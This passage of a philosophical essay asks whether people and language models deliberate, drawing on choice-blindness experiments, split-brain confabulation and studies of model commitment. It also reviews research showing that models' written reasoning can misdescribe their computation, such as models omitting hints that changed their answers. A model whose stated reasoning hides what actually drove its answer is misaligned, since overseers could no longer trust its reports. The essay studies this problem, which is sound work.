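These grounds all concern how far to trust a machine and what to use it for. We already ask more of some people than of others without doubting that they deliberate. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors do not. The junior doctor may well think harder about each patient. The hospital asks more of her because she is more likely to make a mistake and her time is less valuable. It can decide that she is not ready to work alone without concluding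 that she fails to weigh her options.

The same system can also face different standards in different uses. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers AI systems that help doctors decide whether further treatment would do a patient any good. If an opaque system predicts survival more accurately than doctors can, its accuracy may make up for the missing explanation. But disputes over these decisions often arise because families don't know why doctors want to stop treatment, and an unexplained prediction is unlikely to help with that. A hospital could therefore reasonably use the system to forecast how many intensive-care beds it will need but refuse to use it in a dispute with a family. The hospital's choice cannot affect whether the system weighs anything. An automatic landing system that has fewer accidents than human pilots may also deserve our trust even if it weighs nothing.

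Günther and Kasirzadeh come closest to a claim about deliberation when they say we are "in no position" to consider truly opaque algorithms as rational agents or decision-makers. If we only lack a way to find out what the dog network's features mean, that is not evidence that the network weighs no considerations. But if no set of beliefs and goals would predict its behaviour, then on Dennett's account it has no beliefs or goals, and that would count against deliberation. A critic could show this about a reasoning model only by trying and failing to predict its choices from the considerations in front of it.

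We might still want stronger evidence that a model deliberates than that a loan officer does, because we have a much longer record of people weighing things successfully. But if the evidence falls short, that leaves the question open rather than showing that the model doesn't deliberate.

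## The view that giving reasons binds people to them

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) accepts that people often invent reasons for their decisions. But he argues that someone who gives a reason tends to act in line with it afterwards, so an explanation that was false at first can become true. He thinks AI explanation systems lack this tendency.

He uses this to argue against the claim that human decisions are as opaque as automated ones, and that machines therefore need only give the kind of explanation people give. He concludes only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent and trustworthy than automated ones, so machines could still do better overall. Like Zerilli and Hill, he is writing about decision tools, not deliberation.

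### How an invented reason can become true

We usually assume that someone who explains a decision is reporting on her own mind, which she either observes directly or works out from how she behaves. The philosopher Victoria McGeer and others think that when someone says what she believes or wants, she also commits herself to thinking and acting like a person who believes or wants it. McGeer calls this function of such statements regulative, and other philosophers call it mindshaping.

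If a woman says she believes the shop shuts at six, her family will expect her to say so again when asked, to deny that it stays open until eight, and to leave home early enough to get there before it shuts. If she goes out at seven to buy milk, someone will ask what she is doing. We learn as children to match what we do to what we say, because other people can cooperate with us more easily when our statements predict our behaviour.

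Suppose the manager of a small museum has to choose between two applicants for a job on the ticket desk. She picks one because he has the accent of her home town, though she doesn't realise this. When a colleague asks why she chose him, she says that he had dealt with complaints in his last job. She mistakenly believes this was her reason, even though the other applicant had dealt with complaints too.

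Three months later she has another post to fill. She and her colleague both remember what she said, so she mentions complaints in the advert and asks every applicant about them. One man has the right accent but has never faced an angry customer. She likes him and hesitates, but hires a woman who has that experience. If the woman had lacked it too, the manager would have hired the man.

Her explanation of the first appointment is still false, since her later decisions can't change why she made it. But anyone who believed her would now predict those decisions correctly. In Peters's terms, her commitment has added a new cause, which can work with the old one or against it. If she had hired the man after all, her colleague would probably have asked what had happened to the complaints. Peters takes such criticism as evidence that listeners treat a reason as a commitment. If they treated it only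 as a report, they would revise their view of her motives instead of criticizing her.

Peters then argues that such criticism is fairly rare, so people must usually live up to the reasons they give, and those reasons must usually be accurate. This step is weaker because colleagues seldom see enough of each other's decisions to notice an inconsistency. Also, no two applicants are alike, so a manager who ignored her own rule could nearly always point to some other difference between them. Peters says he knows of no study that has compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

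The tools Peters has in mind are like the bank's credit model, where separate software explains the network's decisions but has no influence on them. Suppose the network predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the software reports that the network relies on age, because the two are correlated in the records. The software will keep making this mistake unless a programmer notices. A parole officer who gave the same false explanation might start paying attention to age. Peters thinks the separation is deliberate. If the software could make the network follow its simple explanation, the network would lose the complexity that made it accurate, and the operators might as well use the software alone.

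We trust people's reasons partly because we expect people to stand by them. His practical worry is that users may place the same trust in a system that gives reasons in the same form, even if that trust is unwarranted. Warning users would help, but it could also put them off highly accurate systems.

Peters adds that careful thought may have shaped the hidden parts of human decisions. A doctor learns the grounds for a diagnosis explicitly, applies them for years, and eventually recognises the illness at a glance without being able to say how. Her quick judgement then comes partly from reasons she once considered. Peters admits that people pick up prejudices through similar training.

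Extending this view from transparency to deliberation requires the further premise that people who hold themselves to a reason also weigh it when they next choose. The museum manager did weigh hers. But if she had rejected every application that didn't mention complaints, without comparing any of them, she would have been just as consistent and even easier to predict. Her later conduct also doesn't show that she deliberated over the first appointment. At most, self-regulation lets people turn an invented reason into a consideration they weigh in later choices.

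### What people do after accepting a swap

If people bind themselves in this way, the preferences of those who accept a swapped choice should shift towards it afterwards. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) showed 40 people, mostly students, fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For six of the pairs, participants picked up the photograph and explained their choice. For three of these, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the face they had rejected, and participants missed about two thirds of the swaps. They rated both faces, later went through all the pairs again, and finally rated every face on its own.

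Participants chose the same face the second time in 93.3% of cases without a swap and 56.6% of cases with one. When they had missed the swap, the figure was 43.8%, so in most of these cases they chose the face they had originally rejected. On a ten-point scale, they ended up rating the face they had first chosen 1.2 points above the other face in ordinary pairs but only 0.2 points above it in swapped pairs, a difference of 0.73 standard deviations. The gap was smaller in swapped pairs mostly because they rated the rejected face higher.

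Johansson and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 40 more people, to check whether people simply come to like a face more when they look at it for longer. Half went through the swaps as before, but without giving ratings. The other half spent ten seconds looking at either the face they had chosen or the one they had rejected, and knew which it was. The swaps cut consistency from 83.3% to 61.6%. Looking at the rejected face cut it from 88.3% to 78.3%, a drop that could be due to chance. The larger drop seems to have come from people believing they had chosen the face, although the gap between 61.6% and 78.3% only just reached statistical significance. The experiments can't separate the effect of this belief from the effect of explaining the choice, because everyone who received a swapped face also had to give reasons for choosing it.

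Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that Johansson and colleagues always asked for a rating of the supposedly chosen face first, so participants may have given the first face a higher mark and remembered it later. That can't explain the second experiment, which had no ratings, but it could have inflated the results of the first. Taya and colleagues ran a computerised version with 32 people in Singapore, who rated the faces one at a time, in random order, after making all their choices. Twenty-five of them rated the faces again online about two weeks later. The table shows how far their ratings favoured the face they had originally chosen, in standard deviations of each person's own ratings.

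| What participants did | About six minutes later | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Chose, without explaining | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Chose, then explained the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Chose, then saw the other face as their choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Within minutes, the swap had weakened people's preference for the face they had actually chosen, while explaining a real choice had strengthened it. Participants on average still preferred their original choice after a swap, but by a smaller margin. Two weeks later, preferences no longer differed between the three groups of faces.

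Political opinions may be slower to recover. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked people at a Swedish university to rate on a tablet how far they agreed with twelve policy proposals, such as returning schools to national control, from 0 to 100. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant, two of which the tablet had secretly moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only had to state the position shown, while the rest also had to give reasons for it. Participants could correct any answer, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. Everyone answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week.

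In the first experiment, with 140 participants, people who had accepted an altered answer answered on the opposite side from their original position 73% of the time minutes later and 41% of the time a week later. When they had corrected the alteration, they did so 10% of the time on both occasions. Accepting an alteration moved opinions about 17 points further than correcting it if participants had only stated the position, and about 26 points further if they had also given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern.

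The shift in opinion looks well supported. The software chose at random which answers to alter, and across all the altered answers, including those that people corrected, opinions moved by 12.8 points within minutes and were still shifted by about 4.6 points a week later. The extra effect of giving reasons is less certain, because it appears only among the altered answers that participants did not correct. Those who had to give reasons corrected slightly more of the alterations, so the ones they accepted may have been on questions they cared less about. Across all the altered answers, giving reasons added only 3 points, which could be due to chance.

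These findings also differ from what happened at the museum. The participants judged the same faces and policies a second time, so they may only have become attached to an option, whereas the manager applied her reason to people she had never met. To test whether participants do the same, an experimenter would have to check whether someone who said she chose a face for its curly hair then favoured curly hair in new faces. The evidence that people come to like what they think they chose is fairly good, at least in the short term, but without that test, the evidence that their stated reasons guide their later choices is mostly indirect.

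### Whether models bind themselves

A language model that explains its own answer has a different design from the tools Peters discusses. The same network produces the answer and the explanation, and the explanation becomes part of its later input. The explanation can therefore affect what the model does next, which is the feedback Peters found missing in those tools.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested whether models stick to an answer because it is their own. Working mainly with a small model, Gemma 3 12B, they asked which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. They then gave the model a chance to change its answer, usually with advice from a fictitious second model whose accuracy they stated. They left the model's first answer in the text in half of the conditions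 and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. The model never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and it received no advice.

The model was evidently still processing the question rather than only copying the answer on display. Kumaran and colleagues gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two. When they replaced its answer with the wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the answer shown was its own.

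In their most informative test, they changed only the label, telling the model that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. The attachment vanished, and the model changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Another model's answer should be at least as useful as evidence, because the model could work out its own answer again. The attachment therefore seems to have depended more on whose answer it was than on the information it provided.

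However, the same model lost too much confidence when contradicted. With its first answer hidden, opposing advice reduced its confidence by about 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Supporting advice had roughly the right effect. The model had answered with only a letter and given no reasons, so the experiment shows attachment to an answer but not whether a model would hold to a reason.

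Zhuang, Cao and colleagues came closer to testing reasons in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*. They had models choose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits, and then interpret the neutral ones. Most of the 19 models described those traits more favourably for the candidate they had picked. The bias grew when the prompt suggested that the model was in control of the decision, and it was weaker in some larger models. If this counts as binding, it is an undesirable kind, because the choice distorts the considerations that should inform the next choice.

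*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) adapted a classic method from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. The researcher gently nudges someone to argue for a position she does not hold, as the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025) describes it. People tend to move towards a position they have argued for if they think they did so freely. In two preregistered studies, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then evaluated him. Its evaluations shifted towards the essay's position, even though the researchers had told it not to base its answers on what it had written, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*. In the second study, the shift was larger in both directions when the prompt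 gave the impression that GPT-4o had chosen which essay to write.

The essay remains in the model's input, which alone could explain why its evaluations moved. This less easily explains why apparent freedom made a difference, since the input contained an essay in either case. GPT-4o may have learned the pattern from human writing, in which people who take a position voluntarily usually stand by it. Lehr and colleagues leave the mechanism open and don't suggest that the model is sentient. Peters's argument may apply even if the mechanism isn't human, since it depends on whether giving reasons brings later behaviour into line with them. Because an essay consists largely of reasons, the experiment is the closest equivalent in a model to what Strandberg and colleagues did with people.

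The models in these three studies are old by late-2026 standards. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested two newer ones, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, in an experiment that helps to show where a model's commitment is. He gave each model ten numbered options, told it to choose one secretly, and had the conversation continue with the single word "DONE". When he later asked which option it had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. Every game had exactly the same text up to that point, and in a model with fixed weights, the text determines the internal state. The answers therefore can't have come from a hidden choice made earlier in each game, and there was no choice to report until the model produced an answer.

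Shkolnikov had the software pick an answer at random according to the model's probabilities, left it in the conversation, and continued from there. In about 99% of these continuations, the model's later preference matched that answer. When he asked why it had chosen that option, the model gave an explanation that fitted whichever option the software had picked. In a control condition, he supplied both a choice and a reason for it, that the option's number was even, and the model repeated that reason.

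This resembles the manager's first appointment, which something other than her reasons decided and which she explained afterwards. It is less informative about her second appointment, because the model could repeat the earlier answer by finding it in the text, without being bound by it, just as someone can check her diary to see which film she picked without committing herself to anything.

### One conversation and the next

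Within a conversation, then, Peters's contrast is weaker for language models than for the tools he had in mind. What a model has already said affects what it says next, and the effect depends partly on whether the text presents the earlier answer as the model's own. But these experiments, like the human ones, don't test whether a reason that a model has given determines its answer in a new case.

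Researchers could test whether giving a reason binds a model to it by having the model choose between two job applicants and explain the choice, then offering it new applicants, only some of whom the stated reason favours. They could then repeat the second stage with the explanation deleted from the text. If the model followed the reason more often when the explanation was there, giving the reason would have affected its later choices. Researchers couldn't make the same comparison with the museum manager, because they couldn't erase her first explanation from her memory and repeat her second round of interviews.

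The contrast still mostly applies between conversations. The manager's colleague could hold her to her word because both of them remembered it, but a model with fixed weights starts each conversation from whatever text it receives. If a bank's model tells the plumber on Monday that missed payments count for more than uneven income, that statement can't affect what it tells an electrician on Tuesday unless someone carries it over. The model might give a thousand applicants incompatible reasons on the same day, and none of them would see enough of its answers to complain.

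Developers can narrow this gap by saving a model's explanations and including them in later conversations, or by training the model on them. Peters might reply that the developers would then be doing the regulating, but people also rely on minutes, published criteria and colleagues who remember what they said, and in his own account much of the pressure to be consistent comes from other people. The manager still differs from the model in that nobody has to arrange for her to remember what she said, and she can notice for herself that she is about to go back on it.

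How much this counts in people's favour depends on how long their commitments last. In the laboratory, commitments about faces faded within two weeks, and those about political opinions faded by more than half within one week. Those participants had little at stake and nobody to hold them to what they had said. Peters expects self-regulation to be strongest in medicine and the courts, where colleagues check each other's reasoning, but the swap experiments were not done in either setting.

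Stronger commitment would not always be better evidence of deliberation. Gemma kept its visible answer every time it had a chance to reconsider, but it may have done so out of commitment to the answer, without comparing the options again. The same could be true of a person who defends a political opinion because she thinks she has always held it. The manager's rule about complaints would be better evidence that she deliberates if she dropped it after finding that the people she hired under it were no better with visitors.

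## The view that neither people nor models deliberate as they seem to

The three previous views assume that people deliberate at least some of the time. The sceptical view drops this assumption and treats invented reasons and early decisions as good evidence against deliberation, in people as much as in models. Hardly anyone defends the whole view. The researchers whose findings support it mostly study either people or models, and those who study models usually ask how far readers can trust written reasoning. That is a question about transparency, so the sceptic has to extend their findings to deliberation.

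The modest version of this view is that people and models weigh considerations, but not in the way their words suggest. The radical version is that they don't weigh anything, even when they give reasons.

### Explanations from a part of the brain that did not choose

After split-brain surgery, which cuts the main connection between the hemispheres to treat severe epilepsy, a picture on the left of the visual field reaches only the right hemisphere, which in most people cannot speak. In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes a test that he and Joseph LeDoux gave one patient. They showed his left hemisphere a chicken's foot and his right hemisphere a snowstorm, and asked him to pick the card that went with each picture. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel.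 When they asked why he had picked the shovel, he said he needed it to clean out the chicken shed. This answer came from his left hemisphere, which had not seen the snowstorm.

*A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes another test, in which the experimenters showed a patient's right hemisphere the words "stand up". He stood, and when they asked why, he said he needed to stretch.

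Gazzaniga calls the source of these stories the interpreter and thinks we all have one. He supports this with a guessing game in which a light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom otherwise, in random order. Anyone who always guesses "top" will be right 80% of the time. People look for a pattern instead and are right only 68% of the time, which is what they would score by guessing "top" on 80% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). In split-brain patients, the right hemisphere keeps choosing the top, while the left looks for a sequence and always has a theory about it.

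The psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, similarly concludes that a quick intuition usually produces a moral judgement and that people construct their reasoning afterwards. In his best-known story, which *Stranger than Fiction* retells as a case of everyday confabulation, a brother and sister on holiday decide to have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say this was wrong but struggle to explain why. They mention harms that the story rules out, and when the interviewer points this out, many run out of reasons but still say it was wrong.

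Daniel Wegner, also a psychologist, applied this kind of explanation to the feeling of having chosen at all. In *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), he argues that we feel we willed an action when a fitting thought comes just before it and we notice no other cause. In an experiment he ran with Thalia Wheatley, a participant and a partner moved a cursor together over pictures of small objects. The partner was secretly working for the experimenters and, on some trials, forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. Participants felt more strongly that they had intended the stop if they heard the word "swan" a few seconds before it than if they heard it much earlier or just afterwards. So the feeling of willing is at least partly an inference, and it can be wrong. It may still be right most of the time, since other people rarely control our movements in secret.

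The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He argues that we learn what we think and decide much as we learn what other people think and decide, by interpreting evidence, though we have more evidence about ourselves, including our inner speech. Suppose the woman choosing headphones says to herself, "I'll take the cheaper pair." For Carruthers, that silent sentence is not her decision. Her mind has to interpret it, as it would a remark she overheard, before it can affect what she does, and the decision itself is never conscious. If he is right, this supports the modest claim well but not the radical one, because Carruthers thinks that people do make decisions.

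The sceptic's best argument combines these cases. When experimenters know the real cause of a choice, they sometimes find people giving a false one with complete confidence. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found this in healthy people too. In ordinary life nobody knows the real cause, so nobody checks the explanations people give. The sceptic concludes that people's reports of weighing their options are poor evidence that they do, since they might say and feel the same things if they never weighed anything.

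### Written reasoning that need not make sense

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) give the sceptic her best argument about models in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They accept that models do better when they write intermediate text before answering, but object to calling that text thoughts. A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something, but they argue that when a model writes "aha", its next step differs only in having one more token in its input.

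Their main evidence comes from maze experiments, which *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) reports in full. A standard search method called A\* finds the shortest path through a maze by keeping a list of squares it could explore next. It gives each square n a score, f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is what the distance to the goal would be without walls. It then explores the square with the lowest score, updates the list and repeats. A written log of this search is about as close to a record of deliberation as a maze allows, because it lists the alternatives with a score for how promising each one is.

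Valmeekam and colleagues trained small models of about 380 million parameters each from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 squares. The first model's training data contained only mazes and their solutions. The second model's data also included the correct A\* log for each maze. For the third, they shuffled the logs, so that each maze came with the log of a search through another maze. The table gives the percentage of new mazes each model solved.

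| Type of maze | Solutions only | Correct logs | Shuffled logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Similar, built by another method | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| Long corridors, few branches | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Cave-like, with loops | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |

The model trained on shuffled logs did about as well as the model trained on correct logs, although it never wrote a valid search of the given maze before a correct solution. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained another pair of models on mazes with loops, the one trained on shuffled logs did better on every type of maze, solving 95.4% of the cave-like mazes while the other solved 62.1%. Shuffling only some of the logs lowered accuracy, which recovered as the share of shuffled logs approached 100%. They infer that a consistent format matters more than a meaningful one.

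Even models trained on correct logs did not always search correctly. In one test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only about half of the correct solutions came after a valid log.

They found broadly similar results when they trained Qwen3 8B, an existing model with 8 billion parameters, on the mazes. Kambhampati and colleagues also describe a study of question answering with Llama and Qwen models that found training on wrong intermediate steps and right answers worked even better than training on right steps. All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and none is a leading commercial system.

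Barez and colleagues review evidence that larger models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, often don't mention hints that changed their answers. The evidence also covers arithmetic and competition mathematics, where a model may write that the long side of a triangle is 16, when it should be 13, and then use 13 in the next step without mentioning a correction. The answer can't have come from the line that says 16. Other models have solved problems they previously failed after researchers added meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. Much of the evidence about what happens inside models comes from smaller ones, such as Llama-2 7B, and Barez and colleagues warn that it may not carry over perfectly to larger ones. They conclude that written reasoning is not enough to explain a model's answer, but they don't conclude that the model has weighed nothing.

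Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues more directly that models don't reason. Training rewards a language model for matching patterns in data, and doesn't guarantee that the model will give the same answer to two logically equivalent questions. But people's answers also change with the wording of a question, so if reasoning required this guarantee, people wouldn't reason either. A radical sceptic would gladly accept that conclusion, but it gives everyone else grounds for thinking the requirement too strict. Describing what a model computes as a set of probabilities also leaves open how it computes them, which could include comparing alternatives.

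### Why invented reasons need not be idle

Split-brain patients are a poor guide to how often the rest of us invent reasons. There are few of them, and their surgeons cut different connections. Gazzaniga himself says that the first three cases were unusual in how much language the right hemisphere could handle. In *Split-Brain*, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) report that these patients' perception is largely divided but their control over their actions often is not. In some tests they respond equally well with either hand or by speaking. The classic picture, in which the left hand does things that the speaking hemisphere cannot account for, may therefore depend on the kind of response the task requires.

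The part of the man's brain that explained why he chose the shovel had no access to the picture that had prompted the choice. In most people, the two hemispheres share such information. His case shows that someone can fluently give a false reason without noticing that it is false, but not that people do this when the real reason is available to them.

The split-brain patient's right hemisphere had several cards to choose from and correctly picked the shovel, which went with the snow scene it had been shown. His choice fitted the relevant considerations, even though his explanation about the chicken shed didn't. He may have recognised the match at once, without comparing the cards. But a radical sceptic needs evidence that nothing in him compared them, and his mistaken explanation doesn't provide it.

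Haidt's evidence has a different weakness. As *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* notes, critics doubt that participants see the incest in his story as harmless. Someone may think the siblings took a foolish risk, and being told that nothing went wrong doesn't answer that objection, just as we still blame a drunk driver who got home safely. Participants who fall silent may have a good reason that they fail to state clearly or that the interviewer wrongly dismisses.

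Haidt says moral reasoning is *usually* constructed after the judgement, and his model allows people to reach a judgement by reasoning or to change one by private reflection. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* reports that his original study included a dilemma about stealing to save a loved one's life because the researchers expected participants to weigh both sides. A finding about disgusting stories is weak evidence about how a family decides whether to move a grandparent into a care home.

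The guessing game counts against the idea that people's theories have no effect on their guesses. If looking for a pattern lowers people's scores to 68%, then it changes what they guess, which a story that the brain made up afterwards could not do.

A model trained on shuffled logs had to find a way to solve mazes that didn't depend on the logs making sense, which shows that a model can learn to do without meaningful steps. But a model trained on correct logs may still use the steps it writes, and on familiar mazes 97.7% of its correct solutions followed a valid search. An experimenter could test this by changing one step while the model is writing and seeing whether the path changes.

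That test can also mislead. Barez and colleagues describe the Hydra effect, in which one part of a network takes over when another stops working. If a model still answers 12 after someone deletes the line "144 = 12 × 12" from its working, the model may never have used the line, or it may have used it and then found another route once it was gone.

Researchers have found mixed results when measuring the effect of individual steps in larger open models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. A large share of the steps did have an effect, and a sceptic who says the text never affects the answer has to explain them.

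Text can be part of a computation even if it misdescribes that computation. The model that wrote irrelevant logs did far better than the one trained only on solutions, so learning to write the logs evidently helped. Kambhampati and colleagues tentatively suggest that such text works as an addition to the prompt, making the model more likely to solve the task even if the text means nothing to a human reader. Kambhampati compared this in Quanta Magazine to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory.

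This reply gives only limited support to the view that models deliberate. A model that does better after a row of dots has used the dots without weighing them. Written reasoning is part of deliberation only if a different consideration in the text could lead to a different choice. In the mazes with shuffled logs, the text can't have mattered in this way, because it was about another maze. If that model compared possible paths, it did so in its activations, and the experiment doesn't show whether it did.

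It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the strongest models. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics, and Sébastien Bubeck, who works at the company, told Quanta Magazine that the model reasons as a human would and that anyone can read its chain of thought. But OpenAI published a summary rather than the original chain of thought, and two human experts had rewritten that summary with the help of another model, so readers can't check which of the original steps mattered. The researchers Quanta interviewed, including critics, agreed that results from small open models may not hold for the newest systems. Reaching a long proof through meaningless intermediate text would be much harder than finding a path through a maze that way. This difference is a reason to run the tests on the newest models, but it can't replace those tests.

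### Reasoning with other people

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber accept much of the sceptic's evidence but draw a different conclusion from it. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that reasoning evolved mainly to help us justify ourselves to other people and judge what they tell us. If so, we should expect someone reasoning alone to be lazy and biased towards what she already thinks. In a discussion, her first reasons only need to be good enough to start with, because other people will object to bad ones.

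One of their favourite examples is a puzzle with four cards, which show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the task is to choose which cards you must turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Only about one person in ten gets this right alone, but in some studies most groups do after discussing it. People who were wrong change their minds when someone explains why the 7 matters.

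In a 2016 experiment, Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and others used a trick like those in the choice-blindness studies. Participants solved logic problems and gave their reasons. The researchers later showed them one of their own arguments as if it were someone else's. More than half of those who believed this rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong. Evidently, they could tell good arguments from bad ones but had not bothered to check their own.

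This is hard for a radical sceptic to explain, because if reasons didn't affect people's judgements, their verdicts on an argument shouldn't depend on its quality. The evidence fits the modest sceptic's view much better, since it suggests that studying how people explain themselves to an experimenter who never argues back is not the best way to find deliberation. Haidt, too, emphasises the influence that people have on one another's judgements. The implications for models are less clear, because models don't share our evolutionary history, but the same kind of test could show whether a model's verdict on an argument depends on the argument's quality.

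In *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), the philosopher John Doris starts from a worry close to the sceptic's. Some behaviour has causes that the person would not accept as reasons, like the accent that decided the museum manager's first appointment. If such causes could affect any decision, it seems we can never be confident that anyone is acting as an agent. Doris answers that agency doesn't require accurate self-knowledge. People exercise agency when their actions express their values, and they manage this partly by explaining themselves to each other, even when the explanations are inaccurate. A man who cares about his friends and keeps helping them move house is an agent, even if he explains his motives badly.

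Doris is defending agency and moral responsibility, and his argument needs a further step before it defends deliberation, because the man might turn up to help out of affection without ever comparing that with staying at home. Still, Doris's point that people can act well on motives they are unaware of counts against the sceptic's assumption that anyone who weighs her options would know she was doing so. Carruthers also gives reasons to doubt that assumption.

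### Arguing for the sceptical view

A radical sceptic who publishes an argument seems to expect her readers to weigh it, and she presumably thinks she holds her view because of the evidence. If nobody weighs anything, she is wrong about both.

A defender of the radical view can reply that arguments change minds the way advertising does, by triggering the right reactions, and that she is using what works. She can also reply that she is borrowing her opponents' standards to show that those standards fail, as someone may assume a claim in mathematics in order to derive a contradiction from it. Both replies are coherent, and the radical view could be true even if nobody could argue for it properly.

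But she also wants to say that the experiments support her view. Suppose the patient had said he had no idea why he was pointing at a shovel, and people in Haidt's study had dropped their verdicts as soon as their reasons failed. If she would still be a sceptic, her evidence has nothing to do with her belief, and we have no reason to be moved by it. If she wouldn't, her belief depends on what the experiments found, and she has to explain how it could do so without her weighing the evidence. She could perhaps say that a single striking result triggered her belief, but this is hard to believe of someone who has compared dozens of studies, considered the objections and revised her view.

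The modest sceptic avoids this difficulty. She can admit that she weighed the evidence, though probably not in the way she would describe, and with help from colleagues who caught some of her mistakes. Someone who is sceptical only about models avoids it too, because her argument that models don't deliberate relies only on her own ability to do so.

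## How often people miss a swapped choice or misreport their reasons

All four views rely on a small group of experiments on people. The sceptic needs these experiments to show that people are often wrong about their own choices, and anyone comparing people with models needs a human error rate. The experiments leave little doubt that people can defend a choice they didn't make. It is much harder to say how often they do so without realising it, and the best-known figures are probably too high.

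### The stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, discovered by accident that people's choices of clothes depended on where the clothes lay. They had set up what looked like a consumer survey and had tried, without success, to manipulate how the clothes smelled. In the stockings study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs was the best quality, and they chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when interviewers asked about it directly. Position also affected the choices of 378 people who compared four different nightgowns.

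Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, as an outsider would, rather than by observing what did. On this view, they are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. Another of their experiments supports this more directly. They asked 152 students to read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, but leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect, and students who hadn't read it gave almost exactly the same answers when asked to predict its effect. The readers seem to have known no more about their own reactions than the others could guess.

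These studies don't show how often people misreport their reasons in everyday life. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. They also accept that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that position may have been only one of several causes.

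An effect across a group also doesn't show which individuals misreported their reasons. In a further experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students giving the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. Students gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mother used Tide. But if 10% would have given the word anyway, about half of those who gave it may have been telling the truth, and there is no way to tell which ones.

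Another criticism is that the shoppers may have reported their reasons correctly. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may carry over a habit of shopping around, passing over what they see first in favour of what they see later. If so, a shopper might have felt each pair, thought the last one slightly smoother, and chosen it for that reason. She would be wrong only about why it felt smoother. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues along these lines that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. This reply is plausible for the stockings, but nobody has shown that the shoppers made such a comparison.

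The direction of the effect may not be general either. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several later studies in which people favoured the middle when choosing among items such as highlighter pens, chairs and chewing gum. It matters more for the question of deliberation that the stockings were identical, so something other than their merits had to settle the choice. The nightgowns are better evidence that position can influence a choice between options that differ, although we don't know how much people cared which nightgown was best.

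### Swapping photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that could not be correct. They asked 120 people to choose between faces in fifteen pairs, and swapped the chosen face in three of them. They later used the same kind of task to study changes in preference.

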